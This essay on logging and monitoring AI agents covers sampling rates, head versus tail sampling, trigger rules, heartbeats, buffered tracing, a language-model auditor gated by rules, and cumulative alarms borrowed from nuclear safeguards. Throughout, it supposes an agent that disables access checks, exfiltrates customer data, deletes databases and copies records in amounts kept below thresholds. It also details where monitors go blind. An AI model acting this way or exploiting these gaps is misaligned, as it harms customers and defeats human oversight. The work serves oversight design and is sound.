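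An audit log entry shows only that a process read from a file or database, while an agent's trace also shows what the agent read. A second read may therefore add no information to the audit log. Suppose an agent queries a customer database for an invoice total, then for forty customers' payment details. An audit log that treats the database as a single item would record two similar reads, which Xu and colleagues' rule could merge without changing the result of any trace. Merging the two reads in the agent's trace would delete the evidence of what the agent obtained.

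A safer way to shrink the trace is to remove repeated text and keep every entry. If the agent opens the same unchanged file five times, the company can store the contents once and keep five short entries, each with its own time and a reference to the stored copy. This saves most of the space, and an investigator can still ask why the agent kept reopening the file.

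## Recording a random sample

An operator who samples at random gives every action or run the same chance of entering the log. The log is representative of what the agent usually does, but it will probably omit any particular event. How much that matters depends on how often the agent misbehaves.

### The chance of recording a misdeed

Suppose the example company records each run independently with probability p. It misses any given bad run with probability 1 − p. If there are k bad runs, it misses all of them with probability (1 − p)^k, so it records at least one with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k.

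| Share of runs recorded | Chance of recording a single bad run | Bad runs needed for an even chance of recording one | Bad runs needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 7 | 29 |
| 1% | 1% | 69 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 693 | 2,995 |

If the agent deletes the customer database once, a 1% sample has a 1% chance of including that run. Sampling is better at catching small acts repeated often, even when each is too small to fire a trigger. An agent that copies five customers' details in every run reaches 299 bad runs in about seven hours, which is enough for a 95% chance that the sample includes at least one.

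The formula covers only recording. If a reviewer recognises half of the bad runs they read, the effective value of p halves, and the 299 in the table becomes 598. The formula also assumes a separate random choice for each misdeed. If the company samples whole runs, a hundred thefts within one run depend on a single choice, so a 1% sample has only a 1% chance of including any of them.

Taking every hundredth run is simpler than choosing at random, but Roudière and Owezarski (2019), in *Evaluating the Impact of Traffic Sampling on AATAC’s DDoS Detection*, warn that regular sampling can be biased when the behaviour is periodic. If the agent serves ten groups of customers in strict rotation, every hundredth run will come from the same group.

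### What a clean sample proves

Suppose the company reviews n randomly chosen runs and finds nothing wrong. If the true share of bad runs is q, the probability of this result is (1 − q)^n. That probability is 5% when q is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. With 95% confidence, the true rate is below 1% after 300 clean runs and below 0.1% after 3,000.

A 1% sample takes 30 days to collect 300 runs. In that time the agent makes 30,000 runs, so a rate just under 1% would mean almost 300 bad runs. With a 10% sample, the bound falls to about 30 bad runs. With either result, the agent could still have deleted the database once. To put the rate below one in 30,000, the company would need about 90,000 clean runs, which means recording every run for three months.

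The bound applies only to the period and the kind of work the company sampled. A clean sample from June provides no bound on what happens after the company installs a new model in July or starts giving the agent refund requests. A low rate also doesn't imply little damage, since one run can do more harm than a thousand others.

Sampling is much better at measuring common behaviour. Tanja Zseby argued for sampling in the Software Engineering Institute's *FloCon 2006 Proceedings* (2006), the papers of a network-monitoring conference. In one of Zseby's examples, an engineer examines 100 of 10,000 packets, the small units in which networks carry data. If 10 of the 100 have some property, the true share is between about 2% and 18%, with 99% confidence. The company could use the same arithmetic to estimate roughly how often its agent skips tests by reviewing 100 of 10,000 runs.

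Random sampling also doesn't require anyone to decide beforehand what to look for. The State Department caught the 2023 email intrusion because its staff had already written a rule about unusual mailbox access. A reviewer reading random runs may find a kind of misbehaviour that no one thought to write a rule for. But Zseby acknowledged that sampling has difficulty with rare events, such as stealthy attacks and slow network scans.

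### Sampling actions or whole runs

At a rate of 10%, the company records about 10,000 actions a day whether it samples single actions or whole runs, but the two logs are very different to investigate. Suppose that in one run the agent opens a ticket, turns off the access check, queries the customer database, sends the results to an outside address and turns the check back on. The chance of recording all five steps is 1 in 100,000 (0.1^5) if the company samples single actions and 1 in 10 if it samples whole runs.

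Action sampling has a 41% chance of keeping at least one of the five steps. That is an advantage if the recorded step is incriminating by itself, as turning off the access check would be. The ticket or the query alone would look like ordinary work.

Missing context can also make good behaviour look bad. Suppose company rules require the agent to get approval before each deletion, and it always does. In a 10% sample of actions, 90% of the recorded deletions will have no recorded approval, and a reviewer who treated these missing approvals as violations would be mistaken in every case.

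### Evidence from network traffic

Network engineers have measured both effects. A packet is roughly comparable to an agent's action, and a flow, which is all the packets in one connection, to a run. In *Is Sampled Data Sufficient for Anomaly Detection?*, Mai, Chuah and colleagues (2006) ran attack detectors on full packet records from three links in a large internet provider's network, then on samples of those records.

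A detector run on the full record of 17 hours of traffic from one link found 21 surges in the number of new flows. The table shows how many it still found when run on samples of that record.

| Single packets kept | Surges found | Whole flows kept | Surges found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19 | 36.7% | 21 |
| 1% | 6 | 8.0% | 18 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 1.5% | 13 |

Each row overstates the advantage of keeping whole flows, because Mai and colleagues matched the samples by the number of flows that appeared in them, not by volume. A random 8% of flows contains about 8% of the packets. At that volume, whole flows did no better than single packets, revealing 18 surges compared with 19 from 10% of packets. Whole flows did better in smaller samples, where 1.5% of the traffic revealed 13 surges, compared with 6 from 1% kept as single packets.

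Surges disappear because random sampling adds noise. The detector flagged periods when the flow count varied much more than usual. If the count has mean λ and variance σ², the count after sampling at rate p has a variance of about p²σ² + λp(1 − p). The first term is the real variation and the second is sampling noise. As p falls, the real variation shrinks faster than the noise. In Mai and colleagues' data, noise made up almost 80% of the variance at the lowest sampling rate.

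The same thing would happen to a count of the agent's database queries. Suppose the agent normally makes 100 queries an hour, with a standard deviation of 20, and one hour has 200. That is five standard deviations above normal and hard to miss. In a 10% sample, the expected count rises from 10 to 20, which is only 2.8 standard deviations. In a 1% sample, it rises from one to two, a difference that often happens by chance.

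A second test involved port scans, in which a computer tries many addresses or entry points, looking for a way in. One detector treated a flow with a single opening packet as a failed connection and flagged computers with many failures. When it received one packet in ten, its false alarms roughly tripled. Sampling had reduced normal connections to one packet, so they looked like failures, much as the approved deletions would look unapproved. Whole-flow sampling produced very few false alarms.

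Mai and colleagues also tried two methods that favour large flows. At the middle sampling rate, one method found only one of the 21 surges and the other found two, because the surges consisted mostly of small flows. A company that kept only its agent's longest runs would similarly risk missing events made up mostly of short runs.

They concluded that sampling whole flows at random worked best but required too much work from routers, which would have to track every flow. The example company doesn't have this problem, because the client can already match each action to its run.

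### Which statistics survive

Brauckhoff, Tellenbach and colleagues, in the same conference proceedings as Zseby's talk, report how packet sampling affected the traces of the 2003 Blaster worm. They reconstructed individual packets, with estimated sizes and times, from a week of complete flow records from a Swiss academic network. They then removed the worm's packets to create a baseline of normal traffic, and measured how far the original traffic, worm included, differed from it at sampling rates down to one packet in 1,000.

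Sampling barely changed estimates of the total number of packets, but the worm accounted for less than 1% of packets, so it hardly showed in that total even without sampling. It stood out clearly in the number of flows until sampling removed most of the difference. The entropy of destination addresses revealed the worm even after sampling.

Entropy measures how widely activity is spread. If a share pᵢ of the traffic goes to address i, the entropy is the sum of −pᵢ log₂ pᵢ over all addresses. Traffic divided equally among four addresses has an entropy of 2 bits, compared with 6 bits for 64 addresses. A worm raises the entropy by contacting many new addresses, and a random sample of its packets is also widely spread.

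The company could similarly measure how widely its agent's queries are spread across customers, but it has far less data. The Swiss network carried about ten billion bytes every 15 minutes, so sampling one packet in 1,000 still left several thousand packets in each interval. Sampling one action in 1,000 at the company would leave 100 a day, and only some of those would be database queries. A sample of 16 queries cannot have an entropy above 4 bits, even if the agent has opened thousands of customers' records.

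Roudière and Owezarski found that sampling did little or no harm to their detector of flooding attacks, which overwhelm a service with traffic. Plentiful data explains this result too. They inserted 12 attacks into an hour of real traffic. Eleven of them had more than a million packets each, so even a sample of one packet in 10,000 would have kept over 100 packets from each.

### Dapper and the assumption of repetition

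Sampled tracing in its present form goes back to Dapper, a system Google built to find out why its services were slow or faulty. Sigelman, Barroso and colleagues (2010), in *Dapper, a Large-Scale Distributed Systems Tracing Infrastructure*, explain that one web search could involve thousands of machines run by different teams. Dapper recorded a request's path through all of them.

Google's engineers sampled mainly to avoid slowing down the services they were studying. Tracing every request made web search 16.3% slower on average. Tracing one in 16 made it about 2% slower, and tracing one in 1,024 caused no measurable slowdown. The first production version traced one in 1,024 requests throughout the company, and some busy services later traced as few as one in 10,000.

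Sigelman and colleagues found these samples sufficient for most purposes, because a notable pattern that appeared once in a busy service would appear thousands of times. At a sampling rate of one in 1,024, a fault must occur about 3,070 times to have a 95% chance of appearing in the sample. In a service with 10,000 requests a second, a fault that affects one request in 10,000 occurs that many times in 51 minutes. At the example company, a fault that affected one run in 10,000 would take 84 years to occur that many times.

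Repetition also makes examples interchangeable. An engineer investigating slow searches can learn from any slow search, and usually knows there is a problem before opening a trace. But an investigator trying to find out who received forty customers' payment details needs the trace of the one run in which they were sent, and without it may never learn that they were sent at all. Even if Dapper had recorded that run, its trace would have been of limited help, because for privacy reasons Dapper recorded the names of operations but not the data passed between machines, unless a developer chose to add it.

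Google's engineers recognised that low sampling rates could miss important events in quieter services, so they were introducing adaptive sampling, which aimed for a set number of traces per unit of time. They noted that it was practical for a service with only dozens of requests a second to trace every request. The example company handles far fewer requests than that.

Adaptive sampling weakens oversight when the agent is busiest, because each run is then less likely to be recorded. If the company aims to record 100 runs a day and the number of runs jumps from 1,000 to 10,000, that chance drops from 10% to 1%. Dapper stored the sampling probability with each trace, so analysts could at least correct their totals by counting a trace sampled at 1% as 100 requests.

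### Deciding at the start or the end of a run

Head sampling means deciding at the start of a run whether to record it. According to the documentation of Honeycomb, a monitoring company, the software usually treats the trace's identifier as a random number and keeps a fixed percentage of traces. Every program that handles part of the task uses the same identifier, so they all make the same decision. Alternatively, later steps can inherit the decision made at the first, which OpenSearch's *Sampling Strategies* recommends for most systems. Both methods record complete runs rather than fragments.

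Head sampling takes little computing power because the software never creates entries for the runs it discards, but this also means nobody can recover those runs later. If the agent deletes the database in the ninetieth action of an unsampled run, the logger won't record the deletion because it excluded the run at the start.

Tail sampling decides whether to keep a run after it ends, so it can select runs for unusual delays and rare operations as well as for errors. MLflow's *Sampling Strategies for Distributed Systems Observability* notes that it requires infrastructure that can hold unfinished traces. That is a serious burden at thousands of requests a second, but not at the example company. If each run lasts an hour, about 42 are in progress at once. At 100,000 tokens per run and four bytes per token, their traces take up about 17 megabytes.

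Waiting until a run ends to decide whether to keep its record helps only if the decision depends on what happened in the run. A random choice is equally likely to keep a bad run whether it is made at the start or the end. Waiting can delay detection, because a reviewer who relies on the finished log sees nothing of a two-day run until it ends. A crash may also destroy entries that the logger is still holding.

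Choosing runs by their contents also makes the log unrepresentative. Suppose 50 of the company's 1,000 daily runs contain an error, and the company keeps all 50 plus a random 5% of the rest. Runs with errors then make up about half the log but only 5% of all runs. To estimate how often the agent skips tests, the company must count each randomly kept run as 20. It also needs to keep the random portion because the error rule won't select harmful runs that finish without an error.

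### What agent-monitoring tools advise

OpenTelemetry justifies sampling on the grounds that most requests succeed without errors or unacceptable delays. But an agent can steal data quickly and without an error, so speed and a lack of errors are weak evidence of good conduct. Documentation on agent monitoring tends to advise against sampling.

Sentry's *Sampling Strategies* tells developers to record 100% of agent runs, and warns that a 10% sample misses 90% of agent failures. MLflow likewise advises against sampling for agents and language model calls. Sentry argues that the model calls in a run cost far more than storing its trace. Sentry sells monitoring, so both the advice and the argument serve its interests, but the example company's figures support them. Its 100 million tokens a day come to about 400 megabytes of text, or less than 150 gigabytes a year.

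Following the advice takes care because later steps inherit the sampling decision made at the start. An agent often starts work inside an ordinary web request. If the company samples web requests at 20%, it also loses 80% of those agent runs, even if it has set a rate of 100% for runs that start independently. Sentry therefore tells developers to identify every web address that starts an agent and set its rate to 100%.

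For operators who cannot keep every trace, Sentry suggests recording a few facts about every model call, such as the model's name, token count, duration and whether the call succeeded. These records would show that the agent was busy at 10:14, but not that it queried payment details. An entry for every tool call, with its arguments, would be more useful to an investigator.

Reading time limits review much more than storage does. A person needs about five hours to read one run of 100,000 tokens, so reviewing the 300 runs needed for a 1% bound would take 1,500 hours, most of a working year. The company can record every run and have people read only a random sample. It can sample riskier work at higher rates and keep the agent from predicting which runs will be read. If a customer later reports a theft, investigators can open the run responsible even if it wasn't in the sample.

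## Recording only when a trigger fires

An event-triggered log can record every database deletion and skip the opening of harmless files, as long as someone decided beforehand that deletions matter. A random sample is no more likely to include a given deletion than a given harmless file opening. The log's trigger may be a fixed rule, such as recording any query that returns more than 100 rows, or a trained model that judges each action.

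### Which value to compare with

Transmitting drains a wireless sensor's battery. *Send-On-Delta Concept* (Miskowicz, 2006) analyses a common way to send fewer messages, in which the sensor reports a reading only when it differs from the last reported value by a set amount, δ (delta). With a δ of 1°C, a thermometer that last reported 20°C sends nothing until it reads 19°C or 21°C. In a simulation of a signal that swings and then settles, seven such reports tracked the signal to the same resolution as 59 evenly spaced ones. Evenly spaced reports must be frequent enough to capture the fastest swing, and most of them add nothing once the signal is steady.

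The rule also makes the size of the log predictable. The number of reports per hour is at most the signal's total movement per hour, counting both rises and falls, divided by δ. If a signal moves by 50 units an hour and δ is 10, the log gains at most about five reports an hour.

Bernhardsson and Åström (1999) found a similar advantage in control engineering. Their paper, *Comparison of Periodic and Event Based Sampling for First-Order Stochastic Systems*, studied a quantity that wanders at random while a controller pushes it back towards zero. A controller that acted at fixed intervals had to act 4.7 times as often to match the accuracy of one that acted only when the quantity reached a limit. The second controller also used a stronger kind of push, and the ratio fell to three when both used the same push.

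The details of the rule matter more when misbehaviour doesn't wander at random. Suppose the example company tracks how many customer accounts its agent may open, with δ set at 10. The number starts at 100 and rises by 4 a day.

| Day | Accounts | Change since the previous day | Change since the last report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | first report | first report |
| 1 | 104 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 108 | 4 | 8 |
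| 3 | 112 | 4 | 12, so the logger reports 112 |
| 4 | 116 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 120 | 4 | 8 |
| 6 | 124 | 4 | 12, so the logger reports 124 |

A trigger that compares each reading with the previous one never fires, so after 30 days the agent can open 220 accounts while the latest figure in the log is still 100. Comparing each reading with the last reported value instead makes the trigger fire every third day and keeps the log within 10 of the true figure. Both rules take the same effort to run and differ only in which earlier reading the logger keeps.

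Even the better rule misses harm that leaves the measured quantity steady, such as when an agent copies five customers' details in every run. Catching this requires a test that adds up small amounts over time. *Asymptotic Effectiveness of the Event-Based Sampling According to the Integral Criterion* (Miskowicz, 2007) extends send-on-delta toward such a test.

Triggers reduce the number of reports more than they reduce the work of monitoring. Many sensors take readings at fixed intervals and apply the rule to each one, so they send fewer messages but measure just as often. The company's client would likewise have to check all 100,000 daily actions to find the few worth recording. This would reduce storage and reading time, but the record would still omit anything the client had no access to.

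### What silence means

An observer who knows the trigger rule can learn from the absence of a report. If the last report was 112 accounts and δ is 10, no new report means the current number is between 102 and 122. Suh, Nguyen and Ro (2006), in *Networked estimation using a send-on-delta method*, use this to improve estimates of a sensor's value between messages. *Improved event-based particle filtering in resource-constrained remote state estimation* (2022) applies the same reasoning to any known trigger, since the absence of a report rules out every value that would have fired it.

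How much a trigger-based log helps depends on the trigger rule. If the trigger fires on queries that return more than 100 rows, a day with no records means that no query returned more than 100. If the agent made 10,000 queries that day, it could still have read a million rows.

The inference from silence also fails if a report could have gone missing. *Predictive and Self Triggering for Event-based State Estimation* (2016) notes that silence is informative only under perfect communication. DPS Telecom, which sells equipment for monitoring remote sites, similarly warns its customers that a disabled device and a healthy device with no problems to report both send nothing. If the example company's logger crashes at 2 a.m., the rest of the night will look uneventful.

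Engineers deal with this by adding a heartbeat, a message sent at fixed intervals to show that the recorder is still working. OPC UA, a standard for exchanging data between industrial machines, includes one. According to the OPC Foundation's *5.14.1.1 Description*, the server checks at a fixed interval for anything to report and counts the checks that find nothing. When the count reaches a limit, it sends a "keep-alive" message. Ordinary messages are numbered in order, and the keep-alive contains the number of the next one due. If a receiver's last message was number 41 and the keep-alive contains 43, message 42 went missing, and the receiver can ask for it again. If no keep-alive arrives, the receiver can no longer assume that nothing happened.

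A heartbeat does not prove that the trigger works. Under the same standard, a client can switch off reporting while the keep-alives continue, so the connection appears healthy but no events arrive. The company can check for this by testing the whole chain, for instance with a program that runs an hourly query returning 101 invented customers. If no entry appears in the log, something between the trigger and the log has failed.

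Industrial systems also request a full set of current values from time to time. DNP3 is a protocol that electricity and water utilities use to monitor remote equipment. The DNP Users Group's *A DNP3 Protocol Primer* (2005) explains that a control centre usually requests only events, such as a circuit breaker opening or a voltage moving beyond its "deadband" (the equivalent of δ). Occasionally it requests every present value "as an integrity measure". Schneider Electric's *DNP3 Integrity and Data Classes* says that such a poll also collects any events still waiting in the remote device's memory. *Key frames and delta frames*, by the industrial controller maker Beckhoff, describes a setting that controls how often a complete set of data is sent among the partial updates.

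A full poll, like a snapshot in a delta-only log, corrects the record of the current state but doesn't recover missing events. If a breaker opened and closed again and the device lost both events, the poll will show only that the breaker is closed.

### What triggers miss

People write triggers for the problems they expect, most often errors. AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP03 Implement structured logging and comprehensive audit trails* warns companies that run agents against logging only errors and exceptions, because investigators then cannot reconstruct the full sequence of events. When the agent in the earlier example opened the salary file and queried the payment details, both actions succeeded, so a trigger that fires only on errors would have recorded neither.

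Errors can also be a poor guide to which runs went wrong. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) tests a monitor that applies fixed rules to an agent's trace without calling a language model. It takes about 7 microseconds per trace, compared with 3.6 seconds of model time for the run itself. In one comparison, the monitor withheld the agent's answer on 186 tasks. In a separate run without the monitor, the agent got 100 of those tasks (54%) wrong, compared with 70% of tasks overall. Some of that difference is random variation between runs, but the monitor, which caught little besides errors in running tools, clearly did not pick out the wrong answers.

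Recording only when a trigger fires also loses context. Suppose the trigger fires at 10:14 on a query that returns 400 customers' records. The log has the query, but not the ticket that prompted it, the agent's reasoning, or the step at 10:12 in which the agent turned off the access check. A reviewer would need those missing entries to tell whether the query was a legitimate part of the task.

Some harm is also visible only across several events. An agent working on payroll has good reason to open the salary file, and most agents that deal with customers send email, but opening the file and then emailing an outside address could be a leak. A trigger that checks one action at a time must either ignore both actions or fire on many innocent ones. A rule that looks for the combination needs some record of the earlier action, even though that action didn't fire a trigger.

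### Keeping the moments before the trigger

A car's dashboard camera films continuously, overwrites its oldest footage and saves the recent part when it senses a jolt. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *The Benefit of Hindsight*, apply the same idea to large online services, where one request may pass through dozens of machines. Their system, Hindsight, works as follows:

1. Each machine writes detailed trace data for every request into its own memory.
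2. When a program detects a symptom, such as an error or a slow response, it fires a trigger that names the request.
3. A coordinator finds the other machines involved by following "breadcrumbs", pointers that the request left at each machine it visited.
4. Those machines set aside their parts of the trace and send them to permanent storage.
5. Each machine overwrites the oldest data from requests that fired no trigger.

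Hindsight's design works because writing to local memory is fast. In Zhang, Xie and colleagues' tests, writing a short entry took about 8 nanoseconds. Most of the overhead of ordinary tracing comes from sending the data over a network and processing it, which Hindsight does only for requests that fire a trigger.

The researchers compared Hindsight with the two usual kinds of sampling on a simulated service of 93 programs, modelled on records from Alibaba. They marked a random 1% of requests as problem cases.

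| Method | Problem requests with a complete trace | Highest network traffic | Loss of peak capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head sampling at 1% | about 1% | 1.4 MB a second | little or none |
| Tail sampling | almost all at 1,000 requests a second, 28% at 3,000 | 78 MB a second | 14% |
| Hindsight | 99–100% | 2.6 MB a second | under 3.5% |

Tail sampling did badly under load because the central collector could not keep up, and the machines began to drop pieces of traces. In the Hindsight test, the program fired the trigger for every marked request, so the 99% measures how reliably Hindsight retrieves a trace once a trigger fires, not how often a real trigger would detect a problem. Zhang, Xie and colleagues designed Hindsight for problems whose symptoms a program can detect soon after the cause.

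The trigger must fire before new data overwrites the old, a window the Hindsight paper calls the event horizon. With 100 MB of memory per machine, Hindsight retrieved more than 90% of traces when the trigger came up to three seconds late, but fewer than 20% when it came 6.4 seconds late. The default of 1 GB gives a horizon of about a minute, which is long enough for a slow web request but too short for a theft that a customer reports three weeks later.

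The example company produces far less data. Its traces come to about 400 MB a day, so 1 GB would hold two and a half days. Keeping 188 days, the average time that intruders went unnoticed according to the 2014 industry figure, would take about 75 GB. A buffer that long is a complete log whose entries are deleted after 188 days, and at this size the company has little reason to keep less. It should store the buffer where the agent cannot write, and on disk, because the data Hindsight holds in memory survives an application crash but not a machine failure.

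A Hindsight trigger can also save the traces of other requests. In a test on a shared file system, the researchers sent ten slow requests that blocked a queue, which delayed an ordinary request stuck behind one of them. The trigger saved the ten previous requests along with the delayed one, and the saved traces included all ten slow requests. Someone investigating an agent may also need traces from other runs. If an agent deletes a table with a password that an earlier run left in a file, the trace of the deletion will not show how the password got there. But the earlier run may have happened a week before, so the company would have to select related runs by the files or customers they have in common.

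A faulty trigger that fires too often can use up the capacity that other triggers need. To test how Hindsight handles this, Zhang, Xie and colleagues added a trigger that fired on half of all requests, far more than the system could save. Because Hindsight limits each trigger separately, it still captured nearly every request that set off either of two rarer triggers. VictoriaMetrics (2026), a monitoring company, later presented a version of Hindsight's approach for OpenTelemetry at an industry conference, and says it uses much less network traffic, memory and processing than tail sampling.

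### Triggers that use a language model

A fixed rule can match a command or count rows, but it cannot easily judge whether an action fits the task. A language model can make that judgement, but running one on every action takes time and money. Developers therefore often run a quick filter first and use the model only on the actions the filter selects.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, does this in its "auto mode", where software decides whether an action may go ahead without asking the user. According to the security company Backslash Security, file reads, code searches and edits inside the project skip the check. Other actions, such as shell commands and web requests, go to a classifier, itself a Claude model, that Anthropic described in March 2026. The classifier first outputs a single token to block or allow the action, and it reasons at length only if it would block. It sees the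 user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's text between those calls, so the agent's explanations cannot influence it.

This arrangement suits its purpose of stopping destructive actions. It would do little about an agent that opens a salary file inside the project, because reads never reach the classifier. Without a separate log of reads, nobody could find out later that the agent had opened the file.

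Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, from August 2026, says auto mode leads to fewer harmful actions than asking the user to approve each one. The comparison used real sessions from May and June, which a model graded for the severity of any harm. Anthropic's safety pipeline had already flagged all of them, so the comparison left out any harm the pipeline missed.

### A gate tested on agent traces

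*Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (Zhang, Yang and Xu, 2026) measures what such a filter loses. The system logs every event in the AgentTrace schema and keeps the log where the agent cannot reach it. Before each action takes effect, a rule-based gate determines whether a language model should examine it. Some rules check only the pending action, while others also search the trace, for example for sensitive data that entered the agent's context before an attempt to send data out.

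When a rule fires, the auditor (Claude Sonnet 5.5) reads the task description and the most recent part of the trace and rates the action benign, suspicious or malicious. After one malicious rating or three suspicious ones, the system flags the run, blocks the action and stops the agent.

The researchers did not write the final rules by hand. They began with one rule that selected every action able to change something or send information out. Claude Sonnet 5.5, the same model that served as the auditor, then revised the rules and the auditor's instructions over five rounds, after seeing examples of missed harm and false alarms. The system accepted a revision only if it raised the score

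J = TPR − FPR − 0.1 × (C / C₀)

where TPR is the share of harmful runs flagged, FPR is the share of harmless runs flagged, C is the number of tokens used per run and C₀ is the number used at the start. With this weighting, halving the tokens was worth as much as catching five more harmful runs in every hundred.

For the main test, Zhang, Yang and Xu replayed recorded runs from OpenAgentSafety, a public set of simulated office tasks in which some requests are malicious and some simulated colleagues pressure the agent to act unsafely. They kept only runs that two separate methods had labelled the same way, which removed the ambiguous cases and probably made the test easier than real work. The final test used 81 harmful and 68 harmless runs, on tasks that had not been used for tuning.

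| What the auditor examined | Harmful runs flagged | Harmless runs flagged | Audits per run | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every action | 81.5% | 11.8% | 8.15 | 47,800 |
| Actions chosen by the original rule | 37.0% | 13.2% | 6.64 | 34,000 |
| Actions chosen by the tuned rules | 72.8% | 5.9% | 2.33 | 14,600 |

The tuned gate saved 69% of the tokens and flagged 59 harmful runs, compared with 66 when the auditor examined everything. Tuning changed the auditor's instructions as well as the rules, so the table cannot show how much of the improvement came from choosing better actions to examine.

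The savings would matter at the example company, because each audit rereads part of the trace. At the test's average of about 5,900 tokens per audit, auditing all 100,000 daily actions would take 590 million tokens, almost six times the length of the traces. With a gate that selected the same share of actions as the tuned one, the audits would take about 180 million tokens.

The full audit caught ten harmful runs that the audit with the gate missed. In five of them, the gate skipped the action that mattered. Three of those actions were of kinds that no rule covered. The other two were browser clicks, which the log identified by number without the button's text, so no rule could have told a harmful click from a harmless one. A more detailed log would fix that. In the remaining five runs, the gate selected the relevant actions, but the auditor judged them too leniently.

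The gate accounted for fewer of the missed harmful runs than the auditor did. The system missed 22 with the gate in place, and examining every action would have caught only ten of them.

The detection figures also depend on refusals by the auditor's provider, whose safety filter sometimes would not process a trace because it contained harmful material. Zhang, Yang and Xu counted each refusal as a detection, and 14 of the gated system's 59 detections were based only on refusals. Without them, the system would have flagged at least 55.6% of harmful runs. Treating a refusal as an alarm is a sensible precaution in live use, but a single word can trigger one. In one case, the filter refused a request because the task asked for screenshots to be taken "silently", and accepted it once the researchers removed that word.

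The false alarm rate varied even more. The tuned system flagged 5.9% of harmless runs in the final test but 24.2% in an earlier check on 33 harmless runs. At the example company, where nearly all runs are harmless, those rates would produce roughly 60 or 240 false alarms a day.

Zhang, Yang and Xu also built two small systems of cooperating agents, one in which an outside attacker sought a secret key and one in which a compromised agent tried to have a data store destroyed. In each system, the gated auditor caught all ten attacks and raised no false alarms in ten harmless runs. It used 82% fewer tokens than a full audit in the first system and 86% fewer in the second. But the harmless runs gave the gate almost nothing to react to, and it fired only once in the first system's runs and never in the second's. The researchers want tests with legitimate sensitive work, such as an authorised deletion,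 where the savings would probably be smaller.

Because the system logs every event, an event that the gate misses goes unreviewed but stays in the log, so the company can still correct the miss. When staff learn of a kind of harm that no rule covered, they can write a new rule and run it over the stored traces to find earlier cases. If the system had logged only the events that the gate flagged, the new rule could find only future cases.

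## Many small actions that each stay below the threshold

An agent that copies five customers' details in every run never sets off a trigger for queries of more than 100 rows. Lowering the threshold enough to catch it would also make the trigger fire on a lot of legitimate work. The company can instead keep a high threshold and apply it to the total number of rows the agent copies across runs.

### A small excess for 36 days

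Suppose the example company counts the customer records its agent reads each day. The daily counts are normally distributed and independent of each other, with a mean of 1,000 and a standard deviation (σ) of 100. The agent then reads 50 extra records a day, or 0.5σ, for 36 days, for a total of 1,800 extra records.

The company first tries a daily alarm that fires when the count passes 1,300, which is 3σ above average. A normal day has a 0.135% chance of setting it off, so the chance of a false alarm in 36 days is 1 − 0.99865^36, or about 5%. Once the agent misbehaves, the threshold is 2.5σ above the new average, so the daily chance of an alarm rises to 0.62%, and the chance over 36 days to just 20%.

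A second alarm adds up all 36 counts and fires if the total passes 37,000. The normal total is 36,000. High days and low days partly cancel, so the standard deviation of the total is only √36 × 100, or 600. The chance of a false alarm is again about 5%. The extra records raise the average total to 37,800, three standard deviations above normal, and the alarm fires 91% of the time.

In general, an excess of δ records a day adds nδ to the total after n days, while the noise grows only to σ√n, so the excess equals √n × δ/σ standard deviations. If the agent took 25 extra records a day instead of 50, the company would need 144 days of counts to see the excess as clearly.

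Recording less often removes much of this advantage. If the company records only every fourth day, it has nine counts, and their total has an excess of 450 and a standard deviation of 300. An alarm at 9,500 keeps the false alarm chance at 5% but catches the agent only 43% of the time. The company would have to wait 144 days to get back to a 91% chance of catching it.

If the company records only days above 1,300, it cannot compute the total. The log would be empty 80% of the time if the agent were misbehaving and 95% of the time if it were not, so an empty log is only weak evidence that the agent is behaving, and the true total could be anything up to 46,800. Storing one number a day would avoid this problem, even if the company discarded everything else. Investigators would still need the individual entries to learn whose records the agent had read.

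The total does not reliably reveal a single large action. The table compares the tests when the agent reads 50 extra records every day and when it reads 500 extra records on one day.

| Test | 50 extra a day for 36 days | 500 extra on one day |
|---|---|---|
| Daily alarm | 20% | 98% |
| Alarm on the total | 91% | 20% |
| Alarm on the total, every fourth day recorded | 43% | 16% |
| Alarm on the total, only days above 1,300 recorded | impossible to compute | impossible to compute |

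The company should run both alarms on the full record. Together they would give a false alarm in about 9% of 36-day periods, unless it raised the thresholds a little.

Adding up daily counts also magnifies any mistake about what is normal. If the agent normally averages 1,028 records a day but the company believes the average is 1,000, the alarm on the total will go off about half the time when nothing is wrong, compared with 11% of the time for the daily alarm.

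### Missing plutonium

The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that states do not divert nuclear material from civil plants to weapons, has to look for both sudden and gradual losses. Its *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines abrupt diversion as removing a "significant quantity" in a single action, and protracted diversion as removing smaller amounts that add up to that quantity over an accounting period. A significant quantity is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, roughly the amount at which the agency can no longer rule out a bomb.

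At the end of each period, the plant's operator measures its stock and compares the result with the books. The difference is the material unaccounted for, or MUF:

MUF = (opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock

If a plant starts with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 60 kg and ships 50 kg, the books show 110 kg. If the operator then measures 109 kg, the material unaccounted for (MUF) is 1 kg. A plant that handles sealed, countable items should have a MUF of zero, but one that processes liquids and powders almost never does, because every measurement has some error. Inspectors therefore ask whether the MUF is larger than error can explain, and typically set the limit at two or three standard deviations.

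Nuclear material accounting works badly in a large plant. The IAEA's expected measurement uncertainty for plutonium reprocessing is 1%. In a plant whose balance covers 800 kg, one standard deviation would be 8 kg, which is what the IAEA defines as a "significant quantity" of plutonium. If someone removed 8 kg, a test that raises an alarm at three standard deviations would have only about a 2% chance of detecting it.

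Inspectors can also add up the MUF from several periods. Each period's closing stock is the next period's opening stock, so an error in measuring it raises one MUF, lowers the next and cancels out in the sum. But the IAEA distinguishes random errors, which shrink when averaged, from systematic errors, which do not. A scale that always reads slightly low produces a systematic error and causes the same problem as the company's mistaken average.

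*Analysis of Decision Procedures for a Sequence of Inventory Periods* (Avenhaus, 1982) gives a mathematical reason to prefer the total. It treats the inspector and a dishonest operator as opponents in a game and looks for the test with the best guaranteed chance of detection, however the operator spreads the loss over time. The best test uses only the first stock, the last stock and the transfers between them. In the 36-day example, this means the alarm on the total catches 1,800 extra records 91% of the time, however many the agent takes each day, and no other test with the same false alarm chance can guarantee more.

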